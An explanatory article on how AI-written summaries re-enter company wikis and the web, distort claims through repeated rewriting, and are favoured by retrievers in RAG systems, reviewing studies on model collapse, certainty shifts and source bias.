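# How machine-written summaries re-enter knowledge stores and become evidence for later models

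## How a machine-written summary becomes a source

Language models write summaries, meeting notes, help pages and articles, and people save many of these texts in places where other language models later look for facts. A saved text can serve as evidence for a new answer, even though the model that wrote it only reworded other documents. This happens inside companies, where staff use AI tools to search internal wikis, and on the open web, which chatbots search before they answer.

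A knowledge store is any collection of documents that a model searches for evidence: a company wiki, a database of support tickets, the notes an AI agent keeps between tasks, or the indexed web. Machine-written text is text that a language model produced. Research papers often call it "synthetic" or "AI-generated".

### How a model answers from documents

Without a search tool, a language model answers from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) points out that knowledge stored in weights is hard to update and hard to trace to its origin. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) works around both problems by searching a knowledge store and putting what it finds into the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. Lewis and Perez (2020) introduced the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, where they joined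 a trained model to a searchable index of Wikipedia.

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into passages called chunks, often a few hundred words long, because a whole document usually covers too many topics to match one question well. In a common design, a second model then converts each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) notes in its background section that the match is approximate. When a question arrives, the system converts it into numbers the same way and returns the chunks whose lists are closest to the question's.

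*Test-time Corpus Feedback* (2025), a survey of retrieval methods, describes how a retriever selects the k best documents d₁, …, dₖ for a question q, and a generator G produces the answer a = G(q, d₁, …, dₖ). The formula has no term for who wrote each document. Authorship can affect the answer only if the retrieved text mentions it or the system is built to store and use that information.

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) built a test system from commercial parts. It retrieves the ten most relevant chunks, numbers them, and instructs the model to answer from them and cite by number every chunk that informs the answer. Such a citation identifies the passage the model drew on but does not show whether that passage rests on a measurement or on an earlier summary.

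Many RAG systems search a fixed collection that few people can write to and whose contents the operator knows in advance. Problems start when the collection accepts new text from models.

### The loop in six steps

In an invented example, an engineering firm runs 40 trials of a pump. The pump fails in 2 of them, both below −10 °C, and an engineer files a test report with those figures in the company wiki.

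1. A model writes a summary. A manager asks for an overview of the quarter's tests, and the line about this pump reads "the pump fails in the cold". The 38 successful trials have gone, and so has the temperature threshold.

2. Someone files it. The manager saves the overview in the wiki, next to the test report. Such filing is ordinary office work: tianpan.co's *Provenance Debt in AI Knowledge Bases* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, lists quarterly summaries, release notes, support FAQs and onboarding guides among the texts that teams add without marking them as machine-written. Sometimes no person is involved. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes systems that store past dialogue and the model's own "thoughts" for later retrieval, and some agents maintain entire wikis for their own use.

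3. Search returns it. Months later a buyer asks the company's assistant whether the pump would suit a new site. The overview discusses the pump in general terms, as the question does, while the report consists mostly of tables. The retriever picks a chunk of the overview and misses the report.

4. A later model cites it. The assistant answers that the pump is unreliable and links to the overview. The link works, and the page behind it does mention failures, so a quick check would turn up nothing odd.

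5. The citation counts as support. The buyer sees a claim with a source attached and gives it more weight than a bare assertion. All the evidence behind it is still the same 2 failures in 40 trials.

6. The new answer goes into the store. The buyer pastes it into a purchasing memo and saves the memo in the wiki, where the next search can find it.

The wiki now holds three documents about the pump:

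| Document | Content on the pump | Drawn from | New trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test report | 2 failures in 40 trials, both below −10 °C | the trials | 40 |
| Quarterly overview | "The pump fails in the cold" | test report | 0 |
| Purchasing memo | "The pump is unreliable" | quarterly overview | 0 |

The test report is the root source, the document where the claim first appeared. The overview and the memo are derived documents because their claims come from other documents. A search tool that treats all three as equal evidence will present one series of trials as if it were three.

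This can happen even if no model invents a fact and no person acts in bad faith. *When AI summaries become your sources* (2026), another practitioner's post, describes a chain in which one model drafts a design document from a meeting transcript, a second condenses the draft into a wiki page, and a third answers questions from the wiki, while nobody compares the first draft with what the meeting decided. According to the post, the fault lies at re-entry, where a system takes in its own output as fresh evidence and no person checks it. That seems right for the pump, since the engineer could have restored the figures in a minute if she had read the overview before the manager saved it. Luck can also keep the loop from closing. If the search in step 3 returns the test report along with the overview, the assistant may well use the real numbers.

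Only measurement can show how much accuracy is lost each time a summary is reused as a source. A popular calculation on tianpan.co assumes that a summary is 90% accurate and that an answer drawn from it is 90% faithful, which leaves 81% fidelity to the original sources, and 73% after one more round. These inputs are made up, and the multiplication assumes that every rewrite loses the same share and that no later step repairs any of the loss. A percentage is also a poor measure for the pump example, because "Fails in the cold" is loosely true but omits how cold and how often, which a buyer most needs to know.

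### How the loop differs from model collapse

A better-known feedback loop occurs in training. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., Nature, 2024) reported that models trained on the output of earlier models first lose the rare cases in the original data. After more generations, they produce a narrow range of output that bears little resemblance to that data. The paper calls this model collapse. In its test with a small language model, performance degraded only slightly when every round of training included a random 10% of the original data.

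Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) later tested, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, what happens when the original data are kept. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous training data, error on held-out text rose from round to round. When they added the output to the existing data, error stayed level or fell. A larger training set does not explain the difference, because models still got worse when the team replaced the data with ever larger amounts of purely synthetic text. For linear models, they also proved that error stays under a fixed bound if data accumulate, whereas earlier work had shown that it grows in proportion to the number of rounds if data are replaced. In image models, error rose slowly even when data accumulated. The "real" stories in the text experiment were written by GPT-3.5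 and GPT-4, so that experiment supports keeping the first dataset but provides little evidence about whether people need to have written it.

In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of them in conflict. They argue that many of the gravest predictions assume developers discard all earlier data after each round, which they consider unrealistic, but they take the loss of rare content seriously. The kind of synthetic text also matters. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models and saw no degradation from rephrased web pages, but mixtures containing textbook-style text a model generated from scratch showed patterns that collapse theory predicts. Their study covers a single round of training, so it cannot show the effects of repeated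 rounds.

Theorists still disagree about what mix of human and synthetic data prevents collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs that mixing clean data with synthetic data mitigates collapse for a broad class of learning methods. Yet *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving with scale, and *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) concludes that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied.

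No model weights change at any step in the pump example. The assistant that calls the pump unreliable is the same model it was before the manager saved the overview, and it would give a better answer if someone corrected the wiki. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) accordingly treats the retrieval problem as distinct from collapse in training. The difference matters most for repair. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026), a survey of the training literature, reports that researchers generally consider a collapsed model beyond recovery. By contrast, an error in a knowledge store is in a sentence that a person can read, trace to its source and delete.

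In practice, deleting the overview leaves the purchasing memo in place, with its verdict unchanged and a dead link in place of its evidence. To clean up properly, someone has to find every document that drew on the overview, and then every document that drew on those. According to tianpan.co, organisations rarely record these dependencies, so the realistic remedy is often to rebuild the affected part of the store from primary sources.

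A bad article can also affect answers sooner and more strongly through the retrieval loop than through training. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so a single article is a tiny share of the training data. If an answer draws on ten chunks and one comes from that article, the article supplies a tenth of the evidence, and it can do so as soon as the index includes it. Druck and Smith therefore expected retrieval to produce the sharper collapse, and in most of their simulations a model fed its own earlier answers did converge on nearly the same response every time.

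Errors can pass between the two loops. A web article that a chatbot retrieves this week may end up in a training set next year, after which deleting the article no longer removes the error.

### Three harms

False claims are the most obvious damage. For a buyer in a warm climate, "the pump is unreliable" is unsupported, because every recorded failure happened below −10 °C. Finding such an error requires comparing the answer with the root source or with a reference answer that people have checked.

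A store can also lose diversity while every sentence in it stays true. Suppose the wiki also holds a mechanic's note that the pump is easy to repair and a complaint about its noise. If each new answer draws on earlier ones, repairs and noise may drop out, and staff will read only about the cold. Druck and Smith explain the statistics with a die. If a fair die is rolled ten times, the chance of never seeing a 2 is (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. If no 2 appears and someone reweights the die to match those ten rolls, no later roll can be a 2. The loss is somewhat less final in a knowledge store, because the mechanic's note still exists and a search may yet find it. But a note that no search returns has no effect on the answers. Researchers track this loss by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the distinct words, named items or sources in the replies.

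In a simulated web search by Yu and colleagues, machine-written pages took over most of the results, but answers stayed about as accurate as before. Measuring accuracy alone can therefore completely miss the loss of other sources.

False confidence is a separate problem because it can arise even when a claim is correct. Suppose the overview had kept the figures and five documents in the wiki now repeat "2 of 40 trials failed, both below −10 °C". Each is accurate, but a reader who takes them for five separate tests will believe that 10 of 200 trials failed, and will overestimate how precisely the failure rate is known. Ignoring temperature, a standard 95% interval for that rate is about 1% to 17% with 40 trials, but about 3% to 9% with 200. To catch this, an auditor has to count root sources instead of citations, which the usual RAG evaluations do not do. They check whether the retrieved text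 is relevant and whether the answer is faithful to it, so an assistant that repeats "the pump fails in the cold" from the overview passes both checks.

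## What changes when a model summarises a document

Every summary leaves things out, and most omissions do no harm. For example, nobody needed the pumps' serial numbers in the manager's overview. An omission becomes an error when it changes the meaning of what remains, as it did when the overview left out the temperature and the 38 successful trials.

### Kinds of error

Suppose the engineer's test report also contains her guess about the cause of the failures, and the wiki holds a customer's complaint about noise. A model that summarises these documents can damage a claim in at least five ways:

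| Change | In the wiki | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Drops a qualifier | "2 of 40 trials failed, both below −10 °C" | "2 of 40 trials failed" |
| Widens the scope | "2 of 40 trials failed, both below −10 °C" | "The pump fails in the cold" |
| Merges two sources | Failures in the test report, noise in the complaint | "The pump grows noisy and then fails" |
| Turns an opinion into a fact | "I suspect that the seal shrinks" | "The seal shrinks" |
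| Adds a claim | Nothing about lubricant | "Thickened lubricant stops the pump" |

A merged claim is hard to catch because each half has a source. The trials recorded failures and the customer complained about noise, but no document connects the two.

Researchers often use longer lists. The prompt for checking financial summaries in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten kinds of error, including swapped names, lost negations, jumbled dates and invented causes. A checklist in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) also covers attribution, with a question about whether a summary presents one study's claim as a broader consensus. In the wiki, this error would turn "I suspect" into "engineers believe".

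### How often summaries widen a claim

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) report the largest test of widened scope in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. They collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models, including ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of these, 4,300 summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 summarised 100 full medical articles.

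Human coders then marked whether each text contained a generalised conclusion. They looked for unquantified statements about a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"), results stated in the present tense, and recommendations for action. One abstract reported that an operation on leg veins "was safe and could be performed successfully" in patients with no conventional surgical option. DeepSeek's summary called the operation a safe and effective treatment option for such patients.

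Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion, but the number of summaries that did varied widely by model. With a plain request for a summary, the number was 19 for Claude 2, 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for LLaMA 3.3. After adjustment for prompt and settings, no Claude model differed significantly from the original abstracts in how often it generalised.

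For the 100 full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries that experts had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. These were about as cautious as the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). Reading this as "five times as likely" overstates the difference. If 20% of the experts' summaries had contained a generalised conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 55%, less than three times as many.

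Peters and Chin-Yee used strict coding rules under which even a change from "was" to "is" could count as widening a claim, and they did not judge whether the wider claim was true. They also compared the models with experts writing for other experts, which is a demanding standard. A university press office might have done worse. The percentages describe ten models from March 2025 or earlier, which their makers have since replaced.

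### Newer measurements

Models from 2025 and 2026 still change how certain a text sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, or to rewrite them for newspaper readers and patients. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, then compared each rewrite with its source without being told which was which. Its judgements agreed with the average human judgement better than a typical single annotator's did, though the annotators agreed only weakly with one another about certainty.

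Each model changed the stated certainty in between 37.5% and 64% of its scientific paraphrases. For news-style rewrites, the range was 44% to 75%, compared with 24% for news texts journalists had written about the same findings. The comparison with journalists is loose because they had other goals and more context. For radiology sentences, the range was lower, at 12.5% to 38%. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

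Larger models did not remove the problem. In news rewrites, the rate fell from 75% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 56% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.4 shifted certainty in 46% of its rewrites, but about two thirds of those shifts made the text less certain, so not every model tends to make text more certain.

Certainty changed less often for whole documents. Across 500 academic abstracts, 15% to 25% of claims changed, and increases in certainty were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. Across 800 radiology reports, only 2% to 5% of claims changed. Belem and colleagues treat these document results as preliminary because they have not validated that version of the judge against human readers.

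Another clinical study, *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026), found much larger changes in certainty. Du and colleagues marked 9,184 expressions such as "possible pneumonia" in 1,200 hospital documents, then had three models write handoff summaries for clinicians and plain-language versions for patients. Without a special prompt, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five expressions into definite statements. Du and colleagues scored only phrases that carry a diagnostic status, while Belem and colleagues averaged over every matched sentence in a report, including many that expressed no uncertainty. Scoring only the diagnostic phrases is closer to what a doctor needs to know, but the software that marked them was right only 82% of the time in a human check, so part of the measured loss may be labelling error.

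Unsupported claims also remain common in summaries. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,800 summaries of 200 clinical trials for healthcare providers, patients and payers. Unsupported claims were the main failure in all three models. Giving the models material from a database of medical literature raised an automatic faithfulness score by 0.013.

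A single error rate can mislead because it depends heavily on the documents tested. Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, publishes a widely quoted ranking of how often models add unsupported material to summaries. GPT-5 scored 1.4% on its older test, according to TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did*. Vectara has since introduced a harder set of articles, on which Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026), a blog post reporting the scores second-hand, gives 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores are not evidence that models got worse, because they come from different tests. A summary that omits the −10 °C threshold could also pass such a test, because it adds nothing.

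A general request for accuracy may not help. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, a prompt telling models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. Belem and colleagues had more success when they named the property to keep. After they added three instructions, including one to preserve certainty, certainty shifts in news rewrites fell from 64% to 42%. The remaining increases and decreases roughly balanced, so the average was about right, but many individual rewrites were still wrong.

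The evidence on temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, also conflicts. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7, while Belem and colleagues found more certainty shifts at zero. The two studies measured different properties in different models, so neither result supports one setting for all summaries.

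### When models rewrite the same text again and again

The simplest model of a chain treats every rewrite as a separate risk. If each rewrite preserves a claim with probability 1 − e, the claim survives n rewrites with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

About 74% of claims survive ten rewrites if each rewrite loses 3% of those remaining, and about 35% survive if each loses 10%. The tianpan.co estimate of 81% fidelity after two steps is the same calculation with a 10% loss at each step.

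An experiment on document editing allows a rough test. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave 19 models real documents from 52 professional fields and asked for changes that a second instruction should undo. In one task, the model splits an accounting ledger into files by expense category and then merges them back into one. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so software can score the damage without a reference answer. Each run had ten such round trips. The formula's column below takes the score after the first round trip and raises it to the tenth power:

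| Model | Score after 1 round trip | Formula for 10 | Observed after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 72% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 55% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 56% | 71.5% |

The formula predicts too much loss for all 19 models. One likely reason is that some content is much more fragile than the rest. Suppose 10% of claims have a 30% chance of being lost in each rewrite and the other 90% are never lost. The average risk is 3%, for which the formula predicts that 74% of claims remain after ten rewrites. About 90% would actually remain, but only 3% of the fragile claims would, and a qualifier such as "below −10 °C" could easily be among those lost.

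Belem and colleagues saw a similar slowdown when models paraphrased their own output five times. For scientific findings, most of the change in certainty came in the first rewrite. For radiology sentences, the change continued to grow. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one rewrite and 40% after five. If each rewrite had carried an independent 20% risk of raising a sentence's certainty, the share would have reached 67% after five.

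Errors also cluster. In the editing experiment, about 80% of the total loss came from round trips in which a document lost at least ten points. GPT-5.4 had at least one such failure in 55% of its runs. With the same average loss, a knowledge store may therefore contain many nearly intact pages and some badly damaged ones, rather than pages that are all slightly damaged. Checking a few pages could easily miss the damage.

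Experiments with older, smaller models show how far a text can drift. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news item was about a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, it was about a bus that had been fined $50,000, and after 100 rounds, it was about a small car that had received $50,000 in compensation. The number 50,000 was still there after every round, but it no longer referred to the car's value.

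Using French, German or Dutch as the intermediate language did much less damage than using Thai. In the hardest chains, which mixed two models and four intermediate languages, a factual accuracy score that starts at 1 fell to 0.054 after ten rounds and then only to 0.04 after 100. If the risk had stayed constant from round to round, the score would have fallen practically to zero. When Mohamed and colleagues set the temperature close to zero in a French chain, accuracy dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady. A model with almost no randomness can reach a wording that it reproduces each time, after which more rounds do little further damage. These models had only seven to nine billion parameters, so the study is better evidence about how drift works than about current error rates.

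The value of e also depends on the instructions. Stricter translation prompts preserved more facts in the same study. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined a telephone game among 15 AI agents and concluded that the game's high fidelity came from a prompt telling the agents to pass the message on "as accurately as possible". Office users seldom add such a line, so experiments with careful prompts may understate how much information is lost in ordinary use.

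The formula also assumes that a lost claim never comes back, which is reasonable if each rewrite draws only on the previous version. *ConCise* (2026) bases its case against repeated summarising on the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a text without access to its source cannot add information about that source. A model could still guess "−10 °C", but it could not tell from the overview whether the guess was right.

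A rewrite can restore missing claims if the model goes back to the root source. If each rewrite restores a missing claim with probability r, the share of claims present settles at r/(e + r) instead of sinking towards zero, which is about 77% when e = 3% and r = 10%. A model that writes every version directly from the root source takes the 3% risk only once per version, however many versions came before. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, found a comparable benefit for notes passed between AI agents, where writing each note from the full record recovered 70% to 82% of the loss.

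### Why readers do not notice the loss

A paraphrase doesn't show where something has been left out, as an ellipsis normally does in a quotation. A model could write "The pump fails in the cold" whether the pump failed in 2 of 40 trials or in 39, and a buyer who has only that sentence cannot tell which. In an email to Live Science for *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details*, Peters said that a generalisation can seem harmless or even helpful until the reader realises it has changed the meaning of the research.

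Readers may also interpret the same unquantified claim differently. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such claims, for example "statins reduce cardiovascular events", and found that their interpretations differed. The engineer can read "fails in the cold" as shorthand for figures she remembers, but the buyer, who has no figures, may take it to apply to every winter.

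Cautious wording that survives in a summary can make it look more careful than it is. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), summaries of Japanese video transcripts tended to lose conversational signs of doubt, while formal ones became relatively more prominent. A reader who sees "may" or "suggests" in a summary cannot tell how much hesitation the speaker showed.

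More capable models can make the damage harder to spot. Laban and colleagues found that weaker models mostly deleted content, whereas frontier models did most of their damage by altering content that stayed in place. Counting the entries in a ledger, for example, will reveal a missing entry but not a wrong amount.

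## Why search often ranks machine-written text first

A faulty summary can mislead a later model only if a search returns it. In the pump example, the retriever returned the manager's overview but not the engineer's test report. Summaries tend to score high under both of the common ways of scoring documents, and neither method considers who wrote a text or what evidence supports it.

### Two ways to score a document

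Older search software compares words. Its best-known formula, BM25, adds up a score for each word of the query that also occurs in the document. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, give it in this form:

score = Σ IDF · (k₁ + 1) · tf / (k₁ · (1 − b + b · L) + tf)

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length divided by the average length, and k₁ and b are settings, commonly 1.2 and 0.75. IDF (inverse document frequency) measures how rare the word is. In a store of 10,000 chunks, a word found in 20 of them has an IDF of about 6.2, and a word found in 4,000 has an IDF of about 0.4.

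Repeating a word raises a chunk's score, but by less each time. In a chunk of average length, the part of the formula after IDF equals 1 for one occurrence, about 1.4 for two and just under 2 for ten. Longer chunks score lower for the same number of occurrences. With one occurrence, this part equals about 1.26 in a chunk half the average length and 0.71 in one twice the average.

Neural retrievers compare the query's embedding, a list of numbers, with the document's. The score is usually the dot product, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Many systems then use a re-ranker, a slower model that reorders the best candidates from the first search, often about 100.

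Suppose the buyer asks, "Is the pump reliable in the cold?" The test report consists of rows such as "Unit 14, −12 °C, seal pressure lost" and never uses the word "cold", so it gets no BM25 score for that word. The overview's line "The pump fails in the cold" matches on both "pump" and "cold". It also reads like an answer, which helps with a neural retriever. If the buyer asks about cold and noise together, one chunk of a summary may cover both, while the test report and the customer's complaint each cover only one.

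An overview written by a person would have the same advantages. To test whether machine wording itself matters, an experiment has to keep the content the same.

### The discovery of source bias

For *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (2023), Dai, Zhou and colleagues had Llama 2 rewrite each of 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages. The model never saw the search queries, so it could not work their words into the text. The team then mixed the originals with the rewrites and searched the combined collection. When the researchers and their colleagues checked 50 pairs from each set, they judged the two versions equally relevant at least 98% of the time.

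For the 300 queries about scientific abstracts, the top result was a relevant text in these shares of cases:

| Ranking method | Relevant human text first | Relevant machine text first |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 26.7% | 21.0% |
| Contriever (neural) | 24.0% | 31.0% |
| TAS-B (neural) | 20.0% | 31.7% |
| ANCE (neural) | 15.3% | 24.7% |
| BM25, then the re-ranker monoT5 | 19.7% | 39.7% |

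Dai and colleagues called the neural models' preference for machine-written text "source bias". It was strongest in the re-ranker, which put a machine text first about twice as often as a human one. When ChatGPT did the rewriting, BM25 put each kind of text first equally often (24.3% each), but the neural methods still put machine text first more often.

Rewriting made the texts only slightly easier to find. ANCE ranked a relevant text first for 38.7% of queries when it searched only the originals and 41.0% when it searched only the rewrites. The large gap appears only when both versions are in the same collection, because a tiny difference in score then decides which ranks first. A summary stored with its source competes with it in much the same way.

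BM25 favours human text less when a model has reworded the query. Huang, Chen and colleagues had Llama 3 reword the documents in eight collections and GPT-4 reword the queries. With human queries, BM25 ranked human text higher in all eight collections. With GPT-4's queries, human text lost some of its lead in every collection, and in two of them machine text ranked higher by a small but statistically significant margin.

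Their explanation is that word matching rewards documents whose word frequencies resemble the query's. Models tend to replace "important" with "significant" and "mostly" with "typically", so a person who types the plainer word matches the human text. The paper supports this with a proof about the highest average score a collection can reach, but a higher maximum does not guarantee a higher score. The better evidence is a correlation of 0.95, for BM25, between the match in word frequencies and the observed preference. In RAG systems, a model often rewrites the user's question before searching, which may remove much of the advantage that BM25 gave human text in Dai and colleagues' test.

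### Disputed causes

Dai and colleagues suggested several causes. Neural retrievers and language models have similar architectures and training, and machine text seemed to stick more closely to its topic. It is also more predictable. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log pᵢ)

Here n is the number of words or word pieces in the text, and pᵢ is the probability that a language model assigns to the i-th one given its context. A perplexity of 10 means the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among ten equally likely words.

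In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argued that low perplexity itself raises a document's score. They had a model rewrite the same documents at several temperatures. Lower temperatures gave more predictable text, and ANCE scored that text higher, with correlations stronger than −0.8 in all three datasets.

They also tried to estimate the causal effect of perplexity on relevance scores with a two-step regression. The first step predicts a document's perplexity from whether a person or a model wrote it, and the second predicts the relevance score from that predicted perplexity. Lower perplexity significantly raised scores in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, but in only one of the six combinations that used scientific papers. The method works only if authorship affects the score through perplexity alone. If rewriting also makes the wording more specific, the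 estimated effect of perplexity will include the effect of that change.

Xion and Nejdl (2026) tested the idea more directly in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*. They attached a word-prediction layer to each retriever to measure how predictable a text was to that retriever, then checked whether the more predictable version of a passage also got the higher score. It did about half the time, as expected by chance, and only 42.2% of the time for Contriever on scientific abstracts. However, the added layer came from a standard language model and may work poorly on a retriever changed by later training.

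Xion and Nejdl blame training instead. They noticed that every neural retriever in the original comparison had trained on MS MARCO, a large set of web search queries paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. They therefore tested four retrievers on two collections each, before and after MS MARCO training. Machine text came first more often than human text in four of the eight tests before the training and in seven of the eight after it.

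Contriever's results on Wikipedia passages show how far training data can move the preference:

| Contriever's training | Relevant human text first | Relevant machine text first |
|---|---|---|
| No relevance labels | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| Then MS MARCO | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Or then human Wikipedia passages | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| Or then machine rewrites of those passages | 22.1% | 36.7% |

Training a search model on human-written text does not reliably make it rank human-written text first. When Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on human-written scientific abstracts, it put the machine versions first more often (30.7% against 26.0%).

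In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why MS MARCO has this effect. Passages that people marked as relevant are, on average, more predictable than the rest of the collection and use slightly rarer words. Machine text differs from human text in the same two ways. Training raises the scores of relevant passages and lowers those of other passages, so any feature that separates the two groups can become part of the score, even if it has nothing to do with the query.

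To test whether relevance training contributes to this preference, Huang, Bi and colleagues trained retrievers with different sets of irrelevant passages. In one version, these had all been marked relevant to some other query, so they shared the style of the relevant passages. Machine-written text then took about 51% of the top five places, with higher places counting for more. When the irrelevant passages came from the wider collection, the share was about 55%. The first version also retrieved less accurately, and changing the passages changes how hard the training task is, so they call relevance training a plausible contributor and not the only cause.

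They also found that perplexity was only weakly related to the scores. Across 57.6 million query-document pairs, it accounted for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Most of the variation in scores presumably reflects whether a document is on topic at all, so perplexity could still determine which of two versions of the same passage ranks higher.

Their broadest test covered 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five retrievers trained on relevance labels tended to rank machine text higher in all 70 results, although some differences were too small to rule out chance. Machine text took between 50.5% and 67% of the top five places. The tendency remained after the team lengthened the machine passages, which had often been shorter than the originals.

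General-purpose embedding models varied much more. GTE ranked machine text higher on 13 of the 14 datasets, while BCE ranked human text higher on 12. It is therefore hard to predict which kind of text a company's neural search will favor. To find out, the company would have to test its own retriever on a mix of originals and rewrites.

### When models answer and the answers join the collection

A machine rewrite made without seeing the query can outrank the original only because of its wording. An answer written for a particular question can also rank higher because it addresses that question directly. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, studied what happens when such answers accumulate. They took 200 questions from each of four public question sets and had five models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, answer them from memory. They then added the answers to a human-written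 collection. In each later round, the models answered again using search results, and the team added the new answers to the collection too.

After the first addition, each question had five machine-written texts. They took 20% to 58% of the top five places under BM25, depending on the question set, and 65% to 86% under three neural retrievers. Chen and colleagues point out that these texts may have ranked well because they were more relevant, so the figures don't separate source bias from relevance.

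By the tenth round, human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results in all four question sets. This is partly due to volume. If each of the five models adds one text per round, there are 50 machine texts on every question after ten rounds, enough to fill all 50 places. The simulation leaves out the new text that people would keep writing on the open web.

Search improved at first. With BM25, the share of trivia questions with the right answer in at least one of the top five results rose from 62.5% to 82% when the first machine-written answers were added. But between the first and tenth rounds, this measure fell by an average of 21.4% on questions from Google searches and 19.4% on another set. Even so, the models' final answers stayed about as accurate as before.

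By the tenth round, the top results almost always contained the correct answer for questions the models answered correctly, and almost never for those they answered wrongly. Human-written pages with the right answer had dropped out of the results for questions the models were already getting wrong, so losing those pages could not lower the models' accuracy.

It made the mistakes harder to correct. In the later rounds, the answers to fewer than 1% of questions switched between right and wrong from one round to the next. A reader who opened the top five results to check a wrong answer would usually have found nothing to contradict it. The top results also became more similar in wording, as measured by shared three-word sequences.

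### Adding one synthetic page at a time

Yu and colleagues tracked this displacement with newer models and a more realistic starting point. They sampled 1,000 queries from MS MARCO and collected ten web pages for each through Google's search interface. GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model of the kind a content farm might use, then wrote 20 synthetic pages per query. They instructed it to act as a search optimisation specialist, combine a random selection of the original pages into one article and work in rare keywords from those pages.

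The team added one synthetic page per query in each of 20 rounds and kept the ten originals throughout. They measured three shares: the pool rate is the synthetic share of all available pages, the exposure rate is its share of the top ten results, and the citation rate is its share of the pages that the answering model cited. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, judged each answer against MS MARCO's reference answer. With BM25, the results were:

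| Round | Pool rate | Exposure rate | Citation rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| 5 | 33% | 43% | 56% | 69.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 68% | 77% | 69.1% |
| 20 | 67% | 81% | 87% | 67.7% |

In every round that included synthetic pages, they made up a larger share of the top ten results than of the pool, whereas a random choice of ten pages would give equal shares. After 20 rounds, all ten original pages were still available for each query, but on average fewer than two of them appeared in the top ten.

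Yu and colleagues also tried GPT-5-nano as the ranker. Its exposure rate was 76% at round 10, higher than BM25's, and 80% at round 20, slightly lower than BM25's. They write that it remained consistently higher, which is inconsistent with their round 20 figures. Accuracy with this ranker rose from 68.4% to 70.2%.

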